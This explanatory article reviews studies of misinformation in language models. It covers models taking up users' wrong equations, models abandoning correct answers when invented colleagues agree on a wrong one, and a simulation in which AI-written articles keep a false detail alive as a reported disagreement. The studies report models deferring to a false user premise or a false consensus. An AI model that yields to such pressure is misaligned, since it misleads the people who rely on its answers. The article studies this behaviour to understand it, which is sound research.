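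A user who learned a false fact from a chatbot and never saw the correction may also repeat it in a later question, and the chatbot may treat it as true in its answer. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 400 mathematics problems to test how models handle false information from users. They added plausible but wrong equations, of the kind people produce when they misapply a rule, and looked only at problems that a model had solved without the added equations.

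All eight models did worse. GPT-4o mini, the best of them, fell from 98% to 86%, and Mixtral 8×7B fell from 77% to 26%. Telling the models to correct any misinformation raised GPT-4o mini slightly, to 88%, but lowered Mixtral 8×7B to 21%. In the reasoning that Feng and colleagues examined step by step, models given this instruction made no correction in 17% of cases and a faulty one in about 35%.

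These are old models, and training can reduce the problem. When Feng and colleagues retrained GPT-4o mini on about a thousand examples in which the first step of the answer corrected the user's mistake, its accuracy when given the wrong equations rose to nearly 96%. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a model can work out that an equation is wrong. It could not work out by reasoning alone that a fiddler from Cape Breton has no criminal record.

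Models also respond to how many sources agree. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small models from 2024 answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six invented colleagues and let them answer again. When all six colleagues gave the same wrong answer, the rate at which models abandoned a correct answer rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six gave the correct answer, the rate at which models switched from a wrong answer to the right one rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. The researchers conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

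The asymmetry is smaller than it looks. Both increases are measured from a comparison condition in which three colleagues gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one. That mixture already favours the truth, so correct colleagues could add less to it, while wrong ones had more to overcome. Comparing only the end points, wrong colleagues persuaded the models in 63% of cases and right ones in 52%, and the questions that a model got wrong at first were presumably harder. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed a unanimous group more than 95% of the time, whether the group was right or wrong. It seems safe to say that these models gave great weight to a consensus even when it was incorrect. A correction that appears once among many copies of the error is at a disadvantage with such models.

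### How a claim survives as "some say"

Published AI text can become a source for more AI text, since a model that searches the web will find articles that other models wrote. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated this cycle with four recent models, Kimi-K2.6 and the Flash versions of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Qwen3.8. Each wrote short articles for a general audience on twelve subjects. For each subject, Liu altered one detail in an accurate account. For example, the altered account of a NASA briefing about Mars, held in Washington in September 2015, moved it to Houston.

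Two AI writers running on the same model each wrote one article per round for five rounds. Their source material always included six items with the false detail and two with the correct one. From the third round, Liu split the process into two branches. In one, each writer also received the two articles from the previous round. In the other, each writer instead received more source material, three quarters of it with the false detail. Comparing the branches shows the effect of reading AI articles instead of more source material.

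GLM, one of the four models, then judged whether each final article, including its own, contained the complete false claim, endorsed it or rejected it. The table gives the results for the 96 articles in each branch.

| Final articles that | Outside material only | Earlier articles fed back | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
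| contain it and do not reject it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 | −4.17 to 11.46 |
| endorse it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |
| reject it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 | −3.12 to 10.42 |
| adopt the correct account | 25 | 22 | −3.12 | −9.38 to 3.12 |

Feeding articles back made the false claims more common, while open support for them fell. Only the rise in articles containing a complete claim is statistically reliable, and Kimi wrote six of the seven additional ones. Nearly all the other models' articles contained the claim anyway, so those models had little room to change. The fall in endorsement could be chance, although a second model that judged the same articles also found it.

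Subtracting the endorsements from the unrejected claims leaves 48 articles that neither endorse nor reject the claim in the branch with outside material only, and 60 in the other branch. These articles report the error as something that other people say. One article on the NASA briefing said that "Most community posts place the event in Houston" and that others placed it in Washington.

A false claim can persist as a reported disagreement without anybody deciding to keep it. A model that receives conflicting accounts cannot settle the matter from the material, so it cautiously describes the disagreement, which requires naming Houston. The next writer reads an article that mentions Houston, along with the original posts, and describes the disagreement again. The claim is still repeated in full, although the model no longer supports it.

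The word "most" is also misleading. Posts for Houston did outnumber posts for Washington by three to one, but the six Houston posts were copies of a single altered account, so they are no better evidence than one post. A reader of the finished article cannot detect this, and neither can a model that gives weight to consensus, as Qu and colleagues' did.

Liu also tried to break the cycle by replacing the false detail in some of the returned articles with a vague phrase, so that the sentence about Houston now said that most posts "place it in one location". The edits made almost no difference. In the second of two runs, 36 of 48 new articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it, whether or not Liu had edited the earlier ones. One model that read the vague version wrote that most posts placed the event in Houston, presumably taking the city from the outside material. Editing one article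 does little while the original error remains easy to find.

Two features of the simulation limit what it shows about corrections. Liu supplied three false accounts for every true one, which might be realistic for a viral rumour but not for a settled fact, so the high totals reflect the material as much as the models. The accurate accounts gave the right detail, but no item said that the report about Houston was mistaken, so the models saw a competing account rather than a correction. If the sources had included a clear fact-check, more of the "some say" articles might have rejected the false claim.

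### Repeating a claim and believing it

Thelwall, Qu and colleagues, and Liu all measured what models write. A model that repeats a retracted finding is not necessarily showing continued influence, since the models in Thelwall's test mostly showed no sign of having registered the correction, let alone accepted it. Liu's models wrote whole articles around a claim they did not endorse. Neither result shows what a reader would come to believe.

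Repetition still affects people, because each new article exposes them to the claim again, and familiar claims tend to feel truer. The risk is greatest for someone who has accepted a correction and begun to forget it. An article that stated the false claim outright might remind her that she had seen it refuted. An article that says most posts place the event in Houston doesn't assert the claim itself, so she may remember only the city. But the attribution may instead protect her, since readers may notice that the article doesn't endorse the claim.

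Liu's simulation had no human readers, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could do so by telling people that the briefing was in Washington, not Houston, waiting a week, and having them read either a "some say" article or one on another subject. The researchers would then ask a question that never mentions the location, such as which local reporters could most easily have attended.
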